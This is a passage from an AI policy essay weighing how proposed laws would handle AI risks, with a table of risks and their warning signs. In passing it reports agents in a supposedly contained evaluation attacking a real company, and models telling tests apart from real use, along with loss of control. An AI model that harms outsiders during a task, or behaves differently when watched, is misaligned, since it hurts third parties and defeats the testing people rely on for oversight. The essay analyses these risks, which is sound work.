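The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but people could argue over whether that depends on a company's intentions or on the actual effects. OpenAI meant to run a contained evaluation, but its agents attacked a real company. If intentions decide, the exemption probably applies, and it will cover more harm the worse a company's containment is. If effects decide, companies have a strong reason to improve containment. The act's introductory text also largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights. Doing most of the research for a company's next product might well count as essential, but a court would have to decide.

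The draft SAFE AI Act would apply much earlier. Transformer reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. This liability would cover an incident like the one in July, even though the agents were not part of a product. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of these measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

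Narayanan and Kapoor would probably oppose limits on capability growth. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm occurs, restricts people who did not cause the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. Growth limits and release approvals would both act before harm occurs and restrict developers, though Congress would have passed them in the normal way. Resident evaluators are closer to the transparency that Narayanan and Kapoor support. The evaluators would also help because, as Bengio and colleagues describe, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a single test before release may miss dangerous behavior.

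Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It expects it would do so itself if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. Verifying a pause or slowdown is much harder than checking products before release. Companies can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. For past arms-control agreements, people needed decades to build the necessary trust and methods, and Anthropic thinks there is far less time now.

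### What calm GDP figures can show

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs because growth has been average and unemployment low, but he still fears cyberattacks and biological weapons. He is right to treat jobs and these dangers separately. If a company were close to an intelligence explosion but still used its best models mainly for research, GDP would show little sign of it.

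A research result from inside the company can be more informative than national statistics about whether such an explosion is near, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose someone puts the chance that one is near at 20 percent. If ordinary growth is 95 percent likely when an explosion is near and 98 percent likely when it is not, three months of ordinary growth should lower the estimate only to 19.5 percent. Now suppose the company's AI completes a major research project without human direction, which is 90 percent likely when an explosion is near but 30 percent likely otherwise. That result should raise the estimate from 20 percent to 43 percent.

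Economic statistics also arrive late, some about a year after the events they measure, while the AI Security Institute's cyber results changed completely in under eight months. Stable figures are better evidence about mass job loss, which would eventually show up in employment and output. For most of the other risks below, the useful warning signs are outside economic statistics.

| Risk | Date that matters most | Warning signs |
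|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | When attackers get a capable model, probably months after a company builds it | Cyber tests, reported attacks, how far open models are behind the best ones |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | When attackers get a capable model, plus the time they need for materials and laboratory work | Safety tests before release, suspicious orders for DNA or equipment |
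| Agents attacking outsiders during tests | When a company first lets capable agents act | Records of agents' actions, incident reports, outside investigations |
| Intelligence explosion and loss of control | When AI can do most AI research inside one company | Research completed without human direction, faster algorithmic progress, signs of misalignment; mostly visible only to the company |
| Accidents in hospitals, transport and other services | When organizations in that field give AI important tasks | Error rates, near misses, reports to regulators |
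| One company or government gaining extreme power | When that organization has and uses far better AI than others | Unreleased models, control of computing power, military or surveillance contracts |
| Mass job loss | When employers across the economy replace workers with AI | Starting salaries, hiring and employment by occupation |
| Wealth and influence concentrating through markets | When much of the economy depends on a few AI providers | Labor's share of income by industry, market shares, political spending |
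| Gradual loss of human influence | When institutions routinely leave decisions to AI | How often people review or overrule AI decisions; few organizations publish this |
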